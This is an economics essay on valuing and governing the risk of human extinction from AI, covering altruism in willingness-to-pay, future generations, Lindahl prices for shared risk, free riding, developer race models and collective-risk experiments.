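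Suppose that Ann and Bob would each pay $100 for a safety measure that protects them both. Each also cares about the other's whole welfare, half as much as about their own. Ann might say the measure is worth $150 to her, counting $100 for herself and $50 for Bob's safety. If Bob says the same, the total is $300, and a measure that costs $280 seems worthwhile. But each must then pay $140 for protection worth $100, a loss of $40, and Ann is worse off by another $20 because she cares about Bob's loss.

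Ann's mistake was to count Bob's benefit without subtracting what he pays. If the measure costs $200, each pays exactly what the protection is worth to them, so Bob's net gain is zero and Ann's concern for him adds nothing. The measure is therefore worth up to $200, just as it would be if both were selfish.

The result changes if Ann cares about Bob's safety but not about his money. At a total cost of $280, Ann and Bob now each pay $140 for $150 of value. Each is $10 better off by their own reckoning, and the extra $50 belongs in the sum. People may feel this way about a relative who smokes, wanting him to live longer even if he would rather have the cigarettes.

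A common mistake in valuing extinction risk is to count children twice. The $340 billion that Americans would pay to cut the risk by 1 in 10,000 includes $1,000 for every child. If that $1,000 reflects the whole value of the child's life, it already includes a parent's wish for the child to live. Only concern for the child's survival beyond that should be added.

Road safety surveys have tested whether altruism raises what people will pay. *The Value of Private Safety Versus the Value of Public Safety* (Johannesson, Johansson and O'Conor, 1996) compared what respondents would pay for a safety device in their own car with what they would pay for a public measure that also protects others. Strong concern for others' safety should lead people to offer more for the public measure, but they offered less. *Willingness to Pay for Private and Public Road Safety in Stated Preference Studies* (Svensson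 and Vredin Johansson, 2010) tried to explain the same gap.

Altruism itself may be part of the explanation. In the village below the dam, a flat charge of $60 left the less worried residents $20 worse off. A neighbour who cared about those residents' overall welfare would offer less for the public repair than for an equally good private protection, because they would have to pay for the repair too. People may also distrust public programmes, or understate their valuations in the hope that others will pay.

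These explanations have different consequences for AI. If people dislike imposing costs on their neighbours, a fairer tax would solve the problem and the private VSL could stay in the sum. If they doubt that a public programme works, an analyst who had already allowed for a high chance of failure would count that doubt twice by also lowering the VSL. Protection from extinction has no private version to compare with the public one, so a survey about AI could not measure the gap directly.

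### People who are not born yet

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh points out that these people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages. They also have no market in which to show what survival is worth to them, so present policy reflects their interests only as far as living people care about them.

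Whether future people belong in the sum is an ethical question. On the total view, which Leigh takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a world with more good lives is better, and extinction destroys the value of all the lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and a person who never exists has lost nothing. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value.

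The Samuelson rule is also hard to apply to unborn people. It depends on what each person would give up, or would need as compensation, and an unborn person has no income to give up and no present situation to compare with, so someone else has to assign the value. If a planner gave a trillion future people a VSL of $10 million each, a cut of 1 in 100,000 in the risk would be worth $100 trillion, which is close to what the whole world produces in a year. Discounting shrinks such numbers, but can do so to an absurd degree. Leigh notes that a rate of 5 percent a year makes one life today worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

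Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should leave out future generations' valuations. A policy built on the overwhelming importance of future generations would demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would throw out a government that tried it. They also think such a policy is unnecessary, because current people's benefits are enough to justify their package. About 80 percent of the American life-years that the package would save by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 belong to people already alive. Their share of the $646 billion benefit is about $517 billion, which still exceeds the $400 billion cost.

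This works well for their package because its benefits come within a decade. Living people would receive a much smaller share of the benefits from a measure that prevented a catastrophe in 2090. The case can also fail where the risk is small or protection is expensive. In Jones's model, counting a single future generation nearly doubles efficient spending, so leaving future people out makes a substantial difference even when it does not reverse the decision.

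Shulman and Thornley do take future people into account, through the preferences of people alive now. If present people want to pay for shelters that would help civilization recover, governments should build them. Bergstrom's warning about double counting applies less here, because the sum includes a living person's concern for the unborn but no valuations of their own. Future people would be counted twice if a planner also added a VSL for each of them.

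The sum also omits animals, which cannot pay either. Leigh reports that sentient vertebrates may outnumber people by 1,000 to 1 or more. He also cites an argument that most wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment, so it is unclear whether counting them would raise or lower the value of human survival.

### Whether dying together is worse

Even if we count only the living, adding up separate valuations of separate deaths may leave something out. Each person's own risk can be the same whether people die separately or all at once, yet Jones notes that many people feel extinction is worse.

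Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as preferring, of two risks with the same expected number of deaths, the one with less chance of very many people dying at once. They quote an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which one problem will certainly kill 200 people and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. The expected loss is 200 lives in both cases. Sunstein would deal with the second problem first, because losing most of a country's population does far more than a million times the damage of losing 200 people.

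Survey respondents mostly disagree with him. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich collect, 13 show people preferring the more catastrophic risk, 3 show catastrophe aversion and 3 are mixed. People often choose the more catastrophic risk because it offers a chance that nobody dies. Their answers also change with the wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble when a disease threatened 600 people. When the options were described in terms of deaths, 78 percent took the gamble, but when the same options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent took the certain outcome.

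I would not carry these results over to extinction, would be the natural reaction of anyone who looks at the numbers involved.

 Most of the surveys concern fewer than 1,000 deaths, and in all of them humanity carries on afterwards.

The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family that must fly when one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which. Each member's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves up, but if they all take the same plane, they live or die together and nobody is left to mourn. By that reasoning, extinction would be the least bad way for a given expected number of people to die, since it leaves no mourners. Anyone who rejects this must think that extinction destroys something besides the individual lives, such as the human future or the projects that people expect others to continue.

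Aversion to catastrophes also conflicts with fairness. Suppose that two people face independent 10 percent risks of death, so there is a 1 percent chance that both die. If one of them instead bears a 20 percent risk and the other none, the expected number of deaths is unchanged and they can never both die, but this is plainly unfair. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that the two aims always conflict in this way. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that his proof assumes independent risks. A common catastrophe risk is at the opposite extreme, with everyone facing the same risk and either everyone dying or no one.

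If people themselves dread extinction more than their own deaths, the extra amount they would pay to avoid it belongs in their MRS, and the Samuelson rule applies unchanged. A VSL estimated from wages or car purchases omits that amount. If only the planner feels this way, adding a premium overrides the individual valuations on which the rule is based. The premium need not be large to matter. With growth of 10 percent, a yearly risk of 1 percent and a v of 6, counting extinction as two thirds worse than the same expected number of separate deaths makes the efficient running time zero.

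## Lindahl prices for a risk nobody wants

Adding up valuations shows how much risk is efficient, but not who should pay whom. Erik Lindahl proposed charging each person an individual price for the shared good, set so that everyone wants the same amount. When the shared thing is a risk, the companies that develop AI would instead pay each person an individual price for bearing it.

### Personal prices for a public good

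The lecture notes *Lindahl Equilibrium* give the example of five women who own houses on a lake and want fewer mosquitoes. Spray costs $40 a tank. Amy values the first small amount of spray at $30 a tank, and her valuation falls by $1 with each further tank. Bev, Cat, Dee and Eve start at $27, $24, $21 and $18, and their valuations fall at the same rate. None of them would buy spray alone, since even Amy values it at less than $40. Their combined valuation starts at $120 a tank and falls by $5 with each further tank. It equals the $40 price at 16 tanks, which is the efficient amount under the Samuelson rule.

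At 16 tanks, the five women value another tank at $14, $11, $8, $5 and $2. Suppose the homeowners' association charges each woman that amount for every tank and asks how many tanks it should buy. Amy, who pays $14 per tank, wants more spray until another tank is worth only $14 to her, which happens at 16 tanks. Eve, who pays $2 per tank, also asks for 16. This is a Lindahl equilibrium because each woman takes her own price as given, all five choose the same quantity, and their prices add up to the marginal cost. Nobody loses by taking part, because each woman could have asked for no spray and paid nothing.

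The association would have to find these prices by trial and error, raising a woman's price if she asked for more than the others and lowering it if she asked for less. (Amy could get a lower price by pretending not to mind mosquitoes, which is a separate problem.)

### Turning the prices round

Now suppose AI companies must buy the right to impose a risk on Paula, Miguel and Rita. If the companies paid each person $4,000 a year per percentage point of extinction risk, Paula would accept a risk of about 7 percent, Miguel would accept about 2.5 percent, and Rita would accept none, because she needs $24,000 a year per percentage point even for the first small increase. But all three must live with the same risk, so each needs a different price.

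Let person i receive qᵢ for each unit of risk, on top of her income eᵢ. At a common risk of π she consumes eᵢ + qᵢπ if she survives, and her expected utility is

*(1 − π) × uᵢ(eᵢ + qᵢπ).*

A payment equal to person i's MRS exactly compensates her for a little more risk, so she prefers the level of risk at which her price, qᵢ, equals her MRS. For each unit of risk, the companies pay the sum of everyone's prices and gain Y′(π) in output. If the extra output from each further unit keeps falling, they stop where Y′(π), the MRT, equals that sum. The sum of everyone's MRS then equals the MRT, which is the Samuelson rule.

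Lindahl payments compensate people for bearing the risk, whether or not a catastrophe occurs. Ordinary liability law would not help in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or collect damages.

### Three prices for one risk

In the earlier example, AI brought growth of 10 percent a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, and the right choice under the rule was to stop. If the yearly risk is 0.5 percent instead, the right choice is to continue for another year. That year still adds 0.45 units of output, or $18,000 a year from then on. The prices of the added risk are now about 0.006 for Paula, 0.03 for Miguel and 0.30 for Rita, for a total of about 0.34, which is less than the gain.

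| | Paula | Miguel | Rita | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption | $20,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Price of the added risk, per year | $250 | $1,200 | $12,000 | $13,450 |
| Price as a share of her or his consumption | 1.25% | 3% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Share of all compensation | 2% | 9% | 89% | 100% |
| Gain if growth were spread evenly, per year | $2,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |

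The companies can pay everyone and keep $4,550 a year, so the AI runs for another year.

The prices in the table are exact only for a very small step. The companies would have to pay Rita about $15,500 for her to choose the full half percentage point, because she wants more for each further bit of risk as the payments make her richer. The total comes to about $17,000, still less than the growth is worth.

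### Is it fair to pay Rita 89 percent?

All three face the same chance of dying, yet Rita receives 48 times as much as Paula. The money roughly makes up for the risk Rita bears, so it is not a windfall, even though the difference looks unfair. If she received less, she would prefer the AI to stop.

Equal payments would not solve the problem. If everyone received Rita's $12,000, the companies would owe $36,000 for growth worth $18,000, so they would leave the AI off. Paula and Miguel would get nothing, although they could have agreed to the extra year at their own prices. If the companies instead split the $13,450 equally, Paula and Miguel would get more than their prices, but Rita would get about $7,500 less than hers. This split is possible only if the other two can impose the risk on her.

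With equal consumption, each of the three would have a price of $2,850. The lecture slides *Public goods Part One* (2015) make the general point that redistributing what people start with leads to another Lindahl equilibrium that is also efficient. Someone who finds Rita's share offensive therefore has reason to object to the distribution of income or to ask for a transfer alongside the prices.

Paula's treatment seems harder to defend. Evenly spread growth would have brought her $2,000 a year, but her Lindahl price brings her only $250. The prices cover people's losses and leave the surplus to whoever owns the companies. If Paula and Miguel owned them in equal parts, the $4,550 of profit would bring Paula's total to about $2,500 and Miguel's to about $3,500, and Rita would still get her $12,000. The same prices can hold under either pattern of ownership, so they settle much less about fairness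 than they might appear to.

### A right to be safe or a right to develop

The analysis so far gives the public a right to be safe, so companies must buy every unit of risk from it. The law could instead give the companies a right to develop. Each person would then pay a personal price for every unit of risk that the companies gave up. Each person's best choice would again be the point where their price equals their MRS, so the Samuelson rule would still hold, though at a different distribution of wealth.

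Assume the companies keep all $18,000 a year of growth from another year of AI. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the three prices double to a total of $26,900.

| Yearly risk | Right to be safe | Right to develop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | The AI runs, and the companies pay the three people $13,450 | The AI runs, and nobody pays |
| 1% | The AI stays off, and nobody pays | The AI stays off, and the three people pay the companies at least $18,000 |

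In each row the AI does the same thing under both rights, and only the direction of payment changes. (For a much larger risk the decision itself could change, since people may need far more to accept a risk than they could pay to remove it.)

If the three raised the $18,000 in proportion to their valuations, Rita would pay about $16,000, Miguel $1,600 and Paula $335. When the public has to buy its safety, Rita therefore pays 89 percent of the bill, the same share she receives of the compensation under a right to be safe. Anyone who argues that she receives too much under a right to be safe would have to explain why she should not also pay less under a right to develop.

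If companies have a right to develop, the public's payment to them depends on how much risk they would otherwise have run, which nobody can observe. A company could therefore announce a dangerous system it never meant to build and charge the public for cancelling it. A right to be safe avoids this problem because payments start from zero added risk.

### Do such prices exist?

Personal prices on which everyone agrees need not exist. *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods* (Foley, 1970) contains the main existence result. It covers public goods that people always want more of, and it assumes convex preferences, meaning that a person who likes two combinations equally well likes any mixture of them at least as much.

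Nobody wants more of a bad, but treating safety, 1 − π, as the shared good restores the condition that people want more of it. Preferences over safety and consumption are also convex, at least in the model used here, where expected utility is (1 − π) × u(c), as long as life is worth living and people are averse to risk.

Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, identified a more serious difficulty with markets in the right to do harm. Murty (2006), in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities*, explains it through a firm that suffers from another firm's pollution. For example, a laundry might dry clothes outdoors beside a factory. Smoke reduces the laundry's output, but never below zero, so once the laundry has closed, further smoke does it no harm. As a result, no price for the right to pollute would balance supply and demand. At any positive price,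 the laundry would do best to close and sell unlimited rights. At a price of zero or less, the factory would want more rights than the laundry would sell.

Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, attributed the non-convexity to the way Starrett had set up his markets. Air and water can absorb only a limited amount of waste, so nobody should be able to sell more of that capacity than exists. They treated the capacity as a fixed resource, divided it among its users and let them trade. *Externality, Convexity and Institutions* also denies any special link between harmful side effects and non-convexity. Murty accepts Boyd and Conley's argument for resources in fixed supply, such as land or a lake, but not for harms that production can keep adding to, such as greenhouse gases.

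AI companies produce risk much as factories produce greenhouse gases, but they cannot add to it without limit, because a probability cannot exceed one. The cap that Boyd and Conley had to impose therefore already exists. Extinction also differs from the laundry's case because a person who sold all her safety would be certain to die and could not spend the money, as the owner of a closed laundry still could.

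People in the model will accept too little risk for a market to work. Rita begins to accept risk when paid $24,000 a year per percentage point. She accepts the most risk, 1.2 percent, at about $97,000. At $400,000 she would accept only 0.9 percent, because a smaller quantity already makes her very rich. The most that Miguel will accept at any fixed price is 3.7 percent, and the most that Paula will accept is 7.7 percent. Since all three must choose the same risk, fixed personal prices cannot support a risk above 1.2 percent under a right to be safe, however productive the AI is.

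Starrett's problem can return if people get the money early enough to enjoy it before the danger comes. With log utility, enough money now would outweigh even certain death later. The cap works only when the market trades the probability itself. If people sold years of running the AI instead, someone who had already sold enough years to make her death almost certain would lose little by selling more, and she might offer an unlimited number.

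The larger obstacle for AI is on the companies' side. In Jones's model growth compounds, so each additional point of risk that society accepts adds more output than the last. With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the first percentage point of risk adds 22 percent of today's output, and the tenth adds 163 percent. A company that finds the first point worth buying at a fixed price will find every later one worth even more. Its profit is lowest where its marginal gain equals the price, so it will never stop at the efficient level.

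Setting new prices each year, as in the three-person example, avoids this problem. As people grow richer, the total price of another year rises faster than the growth it brings, until the companies can no longer afford it. Murty's own solution for non-convex cases uses quantities as well as prices. It builds on another idea of Foley's, in which people agree unanimously on the amount of a public good and how to pay for it. For AI, this would mean negotiating a limit on the running time together with the payments.

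Later work has added conditions to the existence results. *Existence of an Equilibrium in Arrowian Markets for Consumption Externalities* (Bonnisseau, del Mercato and Siconolfi, 2022) notes that the earlier proofs for economies with finitely many people assume convex preferences, which sets Starrett's problem aside, and shows that convexity is not enough. In one example, three people share a single good. One cares only about her own consumption, and each of the other two cares only about how far he is ahead of his rival. At any prices that might form an equilibrium, both rivals can afford to be ahead and will accept nothing less, but they cannot both be ahead. No equilibrium therefore exists, although one would exist without the first person.

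A common risk does not create this conflict by itself, because everyone benefits when the risk falls. But the conflict could arise between two countries that each cared mainly about having better AI than the other. Even if they agreed about the danger, there might be no set of prices that satisfied both.

### What fairness means when every choice hurts someone

Economists often test whether an outcome is in the core, meaning that no group could do better by leaving with its own resources. Foley proved that Lindahl equilibria for public goods are in the core. The women at the lake illustrate why, because any of them who left would have to pay for their spray without the others' help.

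People can't escape a public bad by forming a separate group. If Paula and Miguel formed their own society and ran the AI, Rita would still be exposed. What a group can achieve therefore depends on what outsiders are allowed to do to it. Bergstrom and Rader, in *An economic approach to social choice*, give an example in which no Lindahl equilibrium is in the core. They also show that Lindahl equilibria are always in the core if the rules suitably restrict the power of groups to harm others. A right to be safe is one such restriction. Without it, a group able to build a dangerous AI could threaten to do so to get better terms.

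Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, trace the first clear definition of Lindahl prices for public bads to a 2025 paper. They show that this definition sometimes accepts an option that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Their improved version concerns a community that must choose among harmful options, such as landfill sites, and may draw lots between them. Every option harms someone, and no money changes hands. Each person has her own price for every option and must take on a fixed quota of harm at those prices. She picks the mix of options that hurts her least, and in equilibrium everyone picks the same mix.

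Such an equilibrium always exists, but it can be very unfair. If two people have one unpleasant chore to do, giving it entirely to either of them is an equilibrium. Cookson and colleagues therefore concentrate on equilibria in which everyone bears some expected harm. In these equilibria, if each of n people has some option that harms only her, each person's expected harm is at most 1/n of the worst she could suffer. Chores meet this condition because any one person could do them all.

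Outside that special case, an equilibrium in which everyone bears some cost may not exist, or it may favour the wrong side. In the earlier example with a yearly risk of 1 percent and evenly spread growth, Paula and Miguel want another year of AI and Rita wants to stop. Running the AI harms only Rita, and stopping it harms the other two. If they draw lots and nobody can pay anyone, the equilibrium stops the AI with probability two thirds, although two of the three want to continue. The probability of stopping rises with the size of the majority that wants to continue, reaching 90 percent with nine people in favour and Rita alone against.

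Cookson and colleagues propose an alternative that avoids this. It measures how much better each person does than under her worst option and chooses the lottery that maximizes the product of these gains. In the three-person case, the AI then runs with probability two thirds. But it does worse with chores, where it can give someone more than her fair share. Cookson and colleagues leave open whether one rule can handle both kinds of problem.

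The reassuring case depends on harm falling on only one person, so it does not carry over to extinction, which harms everyone. If two options differ only in the size of the common risk, everyone prefers the smaller risk and the equilibrium selects it, so the question of fairness between people hardly arises. The unfair results become relevant once growth is at stake, because stopping the AI then also harms people.

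Even so, a lottery without payments is a poor guide when people can compensate each other. It doesn't account for how strongly each person feels compared with the others, so Rita's net loss of $12,000 from another year counts no more than Paula's loss of $1,500 from stopping. With payments, that difference makes Rita's bargain with the other two possible. If people also have a right to be safe, anyone who dislikes her personal price can ask for zero risk, which no lottery over harmful options allows.

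## Why voluntary restraint falls short

Lindahl prices require an authority that can collect and pay them. No such authority exists for AI risk, so the level of risk depends on what people, companies and states choose to do on their own. Each bears the full cost of its own caution but receives only part of the benefit.

Suppose the residents of the village below the dam can reinforce the wall piece by piece, with each $60 lowering the chance of a burst by 1 in 100 million. A resident who gives $60 gets protection worth 10 cents to her, and her neighbours together get protection worth $99.90. Her $60 barely changes her own safety whether or not the others give, so she is better off keeping it. Leaving others to pay for a benefit one will receive anyway is called free riding.

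People can free ride on others' efforts to reduce a danger even when it worries them a great deal. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Most of those 63 percent could send money to a safety laboratory, but the added safety would be worth a tiny fraction of a cent to each of them.

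### What voluntary giving adds up to

Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian worked out the standard theory of voluntary giving in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Each person divides her income between her own consumption and a gift to the public good, taking everyone else's gifts as given. In equilibrium, nobody wants to change her gift. Each giver contributes until her own MRS equals the MRT, whereas the Samuelson rule requires the sum of everyone's MRS to equal the MRT.

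Suppose that Paula, Miguel and Rita earn $20,000, $40,000 and $120,000, and each can give to a safety fund. Each wants the fund to equal a tenth of the sum of their own income and the others' gifts. Rita gives $12,000. That is more than the $5,200 Miguel wants in the fund, so he gives nothing, and neither does Paula. Another dollar in the fund would then be worth $1 to Rita, 37 cents to Miguel and 19 cents to Paula. Together they value it at $1.56, but none of them would gain by giving it alone. The efficient fund is $18,000.

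Now a neighbour, Sam, arrives with an income of $127,000 and the same tastes. He gives $10,000, Rita cuts her gift to $3,000, and the fund grows by only $1,000. If the government then takes $2,000 from Sam and gives it to Rita, he gives $2,000 less and she gives $2,000 more. The fund stays at $13,000, and each of them still consumes $117,000. This is the neutrality result, which Peter Warr first proved in 1983. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that it holds when the transfer is among people who give and is small enough that they all keep giving.

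Public spending can displace private gifts in the same way. If the government taxed Rita $1,000 before Sam's arrival and spent the money on safety, she would cut her gift by $1,000. The same tax on Paula would enlarge the fund by only $100, because Rita would cut her gift by $900. This is a weak argument against public spending on AI safety, though, because there is so little private giving to displace. If donors now give about $100 million a year, a public programme of $10 billion could displace gifts worth at most 1 percent of its budget.

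As the number of potential givers grows, giving becomes concentrated among the rich. Faias and colleagues cite a proof by James Andreoni that in a very large group only the richest person gives. They also cite a result by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler that everyone can gain when people who contribute nothing give money to someone who does contribute. For example, thirty people like Miguel could each pay Rita $1. She would put $3 of the $30 into the fund, and each of the thirty would value that $3 at $1.11. But they would have to act together, because if Miguel alone paid her $1, he would get back less than 4 cents' worth of safety.

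People give more than this theory predicts, partly because they enjoy giving. But that enjoyment comes from the act of giving, so there is no reason to expect it to bring the total near the efficient amount.

### Jones's condition without the N

In Jones's model of safety spending, someone who thinks only of herself leaves out the factor N, the number of people in the group. In his test for zero spending, the product of effectiveness, years and willingness to pay is the dollar value to the whole group of the safety that the first dollar buys. That product is 3 in his baseline or, with his units corrected, at an initial risk of 10 percent.

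The average American, one of 340 million, receives about a millionth of a cent of that $3, so she contributes nothing. Someone with 1,000 times the average valuation would still receive only about a thousandth of a cent.

The first dollar spent produces $3 of total benefit, so a bigger member, such as a state, contributes only if it receives more than a third of that benefit. This threshold assumes that nobody else is spending yet and that the member counts only benefits to its own people. It also relies on Jones's approximation that effectiveness multiplied by the number of years is 5. His exact formula gives 6.93, which raises the value of the first dollar to about $4.20 and lowers the threshold to about a quarter.

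The same numbers apply to the whole world if removing half of the removable risk takes a year of world output. With VSLs proportional to income, the United States would get about a quarter of the benefit and would be nearly indifferent about spending its first dollar. Every smaller country would wait for others to pay.

Cheap measures are much less vulnerable to this problem. A programme worth ten times its cost to the world is worth two and a half times its cost to Americans alone, so their government should pay for it even if no other country helps. For an individual, the personal benefit of contributing almost never exceeds the cost. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, a selfish donor should give only if each dollar lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 10 million, a rate at which $1 million would eliminate a 10 percent risk.

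### Two developers and one catastrophe

A company that slows down gives up money and may also lose the race to a rival. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work people do. The first to release it takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same ruin if it is not.

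Suppose the prize for releasing a system first is worth 100, releasing it costs 5, and release carries a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that costs each developer 1,000. The first to release expects 90 from the prize, loses 100 in expected damage and pays the 5, which leaves −15. A developer that holds back while its rival releases gets no prize and still bears the expected loss of 100. Going first is therefore better by 85, even though its expected value is negative. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from about 6 to about 117.

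Making the catastrophe worse does not change the 85, because a developer faces the same expected loss from it whether it leads or follows. But this depends on the assumption in Tan's equations that a rival will release the system anyway, at the same risk. If the rival would also hold back, a developer that waits gains nothing but avoids the catastrophe.

| Ruin to each developer | Advantage of going first if the rival would release anyway | Payoff from releasing if the rival would hold back | Joint payoff of the two developers from a release |
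|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 85 | 35 | −15 |
| 1,000 | 85 | −15 | −115 |
| 10,000 | 85 | −915 | −1,915 |

A developer's belief about its rival then matters as much as the size of the danger. With a ruin of 1,000, a developer should release the system if it sees more than a 15 percent chance that its rival would otherwise do so. With a ruin of 10,000, that chance must be above 91.5 percent. A worse catastrophe therefore deters a developer unless the developer is almost sure that its restraint would make no difference. With a ruin of 500, the two face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would release whatever the other did, although together they lose by it.

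Tan contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that waits can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. He also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He responds that their model describes the time before a race begins, while in his the rival is already accelerating. The two results are compatible because they depend on different beliefs about the rival.

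The last column follows Tan's planner, who counts only the ruin of the two developers. If the developers are the United States and China, this omits the people of every other country, and if they are two companies, it omits almost all of humanity. The Samuelson rule would add all of these people's valuations too, so the gap between the private and the social decision is far wider than the factor of two in the model.

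How much the loser would lose is also disputed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner could dominate the others completely. They also argue that racing itself raises the danger, partly by making nuclear war more likely, and conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. If the loser kept 30 percent of the prize, the advantage of going first in the example would fall from 85 to 31. That weakens the case for racing considerably, but a developer certain that its rival would go ahead would still want to be first.

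Officials may reason the same way about rival states. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

### Developers would die too

A common reply is that self-interest should make AI company leaders careful, because they would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else.

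The reply is a good one when the risk is large and there is only one developer. With a risk aversion of 2, no payment could compensate Rita for a risk above 4.8 percent, and the head of an AI company is much richer than Rita. That person ought to refuse to release a system with a 10 percent risk if nobody else would build one.

The reply is much weaker for small risks. An executive with a VSL of $1 billion, 100 times the usual figure, should accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 for anything over $100,000, and an early release could add far more than that to the value of her shares. Counting all 5,000 employees of her company, at $10 million each, adds only $5 million to the $100,000. The same risk costs Americans as a whole $340 billion.

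Competition weakens voluntary restraint further. An executive who expects another company to take the same risk next month cannot save her own life by waiting, and she may think her company would be the safer one to go first. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium" and finds the argument in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. For example, if a developer puts the risk of its own system at 8 percent and its rival's at 10 percent, the difference adds 20 to the advantage of going first when it values the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000, and 200 when it values the loss at 10,000. A developer that believes it is safer therefore races harder the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be. If one company really is safer, its lead lowers the risk, but two companies can each believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong.

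Even without this motive, restraint can fail because companies disagree about the risk. If ten companies estimate the same danger and nine decide to hold back, the tenth can still release its system. The most optimistic company then effectively makes the decision, and it has probably underestimated the risk.

### The number of companies and their resources

Tan expects the ruin to cancel out regardless of how many developers take part. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the number matters a great deal. In their model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays the result. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

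Their model also has a critical number of companies, above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for a company. The companies race even then. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. With few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers have enough for both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and giving more support to those that remain. This will trouble anyone who also worries about the power of a few AI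 companies, and the model offers no way to weigh that worry against the risk.

In the theory of private provision, one person's gift leads others to give less, as Rita did when Sam gave to the safety fund. Restraint has the opposite effect in this model of the race. When a company credibly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too, because they have less need to hurry. A pause by one company could therefore do more good than its share of the industry suggests. This depends on whether rivals believe the commitment, and on whether they see a slower competitor as a reason to relax or as a chance to pull ahead.

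### Experiments with a shared loss

Economists have run laboratory tests of whether people free ride when they face a common danger, mostly with climate change in mind. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested whether a group would reach a shared target when every member suffered if it failed. Six players each started with €40 and could pay in €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group paid in less than €120 in total, there was a 90 percent chance that everyone would lose whatever they had left.

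A player who paid €2 every round would take home €20 if the target was met. If nobody paid, each could expect only €4. Yet only five of ten groups reached the target, and those five barely did, according to the news agency IPS. Some players paid at first and then stopped, hoping the others would make up the difference.

Those incentives depend on a very high risk. At 50 percent, paying nothing would also have left a person with €20 on average, and at 10 percent, with €36. Most estimates of the risk from AI are closer to 10 percent than to 90, although a person would lose much more than €40 in a catastrophe.

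Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when nobody knows how much effort is enough. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. In the basic version, each player lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. In other versions, the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, the required number of chips was a random number between 100 and 200, or both. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged chips, but the pledges were not binding.

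| What the players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Players who bought fewer than they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required number and size of loss | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 | 2% |
| Required number only | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 | 2% |
| Size of loss only | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 | 82% |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 | 75% |

The value of one chip explains the collapse. When everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips, and the other nine players have bought 135, the last player can buy the remaining 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. When the requirement could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Adding the €0.05 that each chip returns to every player, an expensive chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. Because it costs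 €1, the group gains if someone buys it, but a selfish player won't.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups still cooperate when uncertainty about the threshold is small, but that cooperation fails once the uncertainty passes a certain size. According to a review in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold.

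AI resembles the versions of the experiments with an unknown requirement. Nobody knows how much testing is enough or how capable a system must be to become dangerous. The experiments suggest that if researchers agreed on a clear warning line, companies and states would find restraint much easier, even if they still disagreed about how bad a catastrophe would be.

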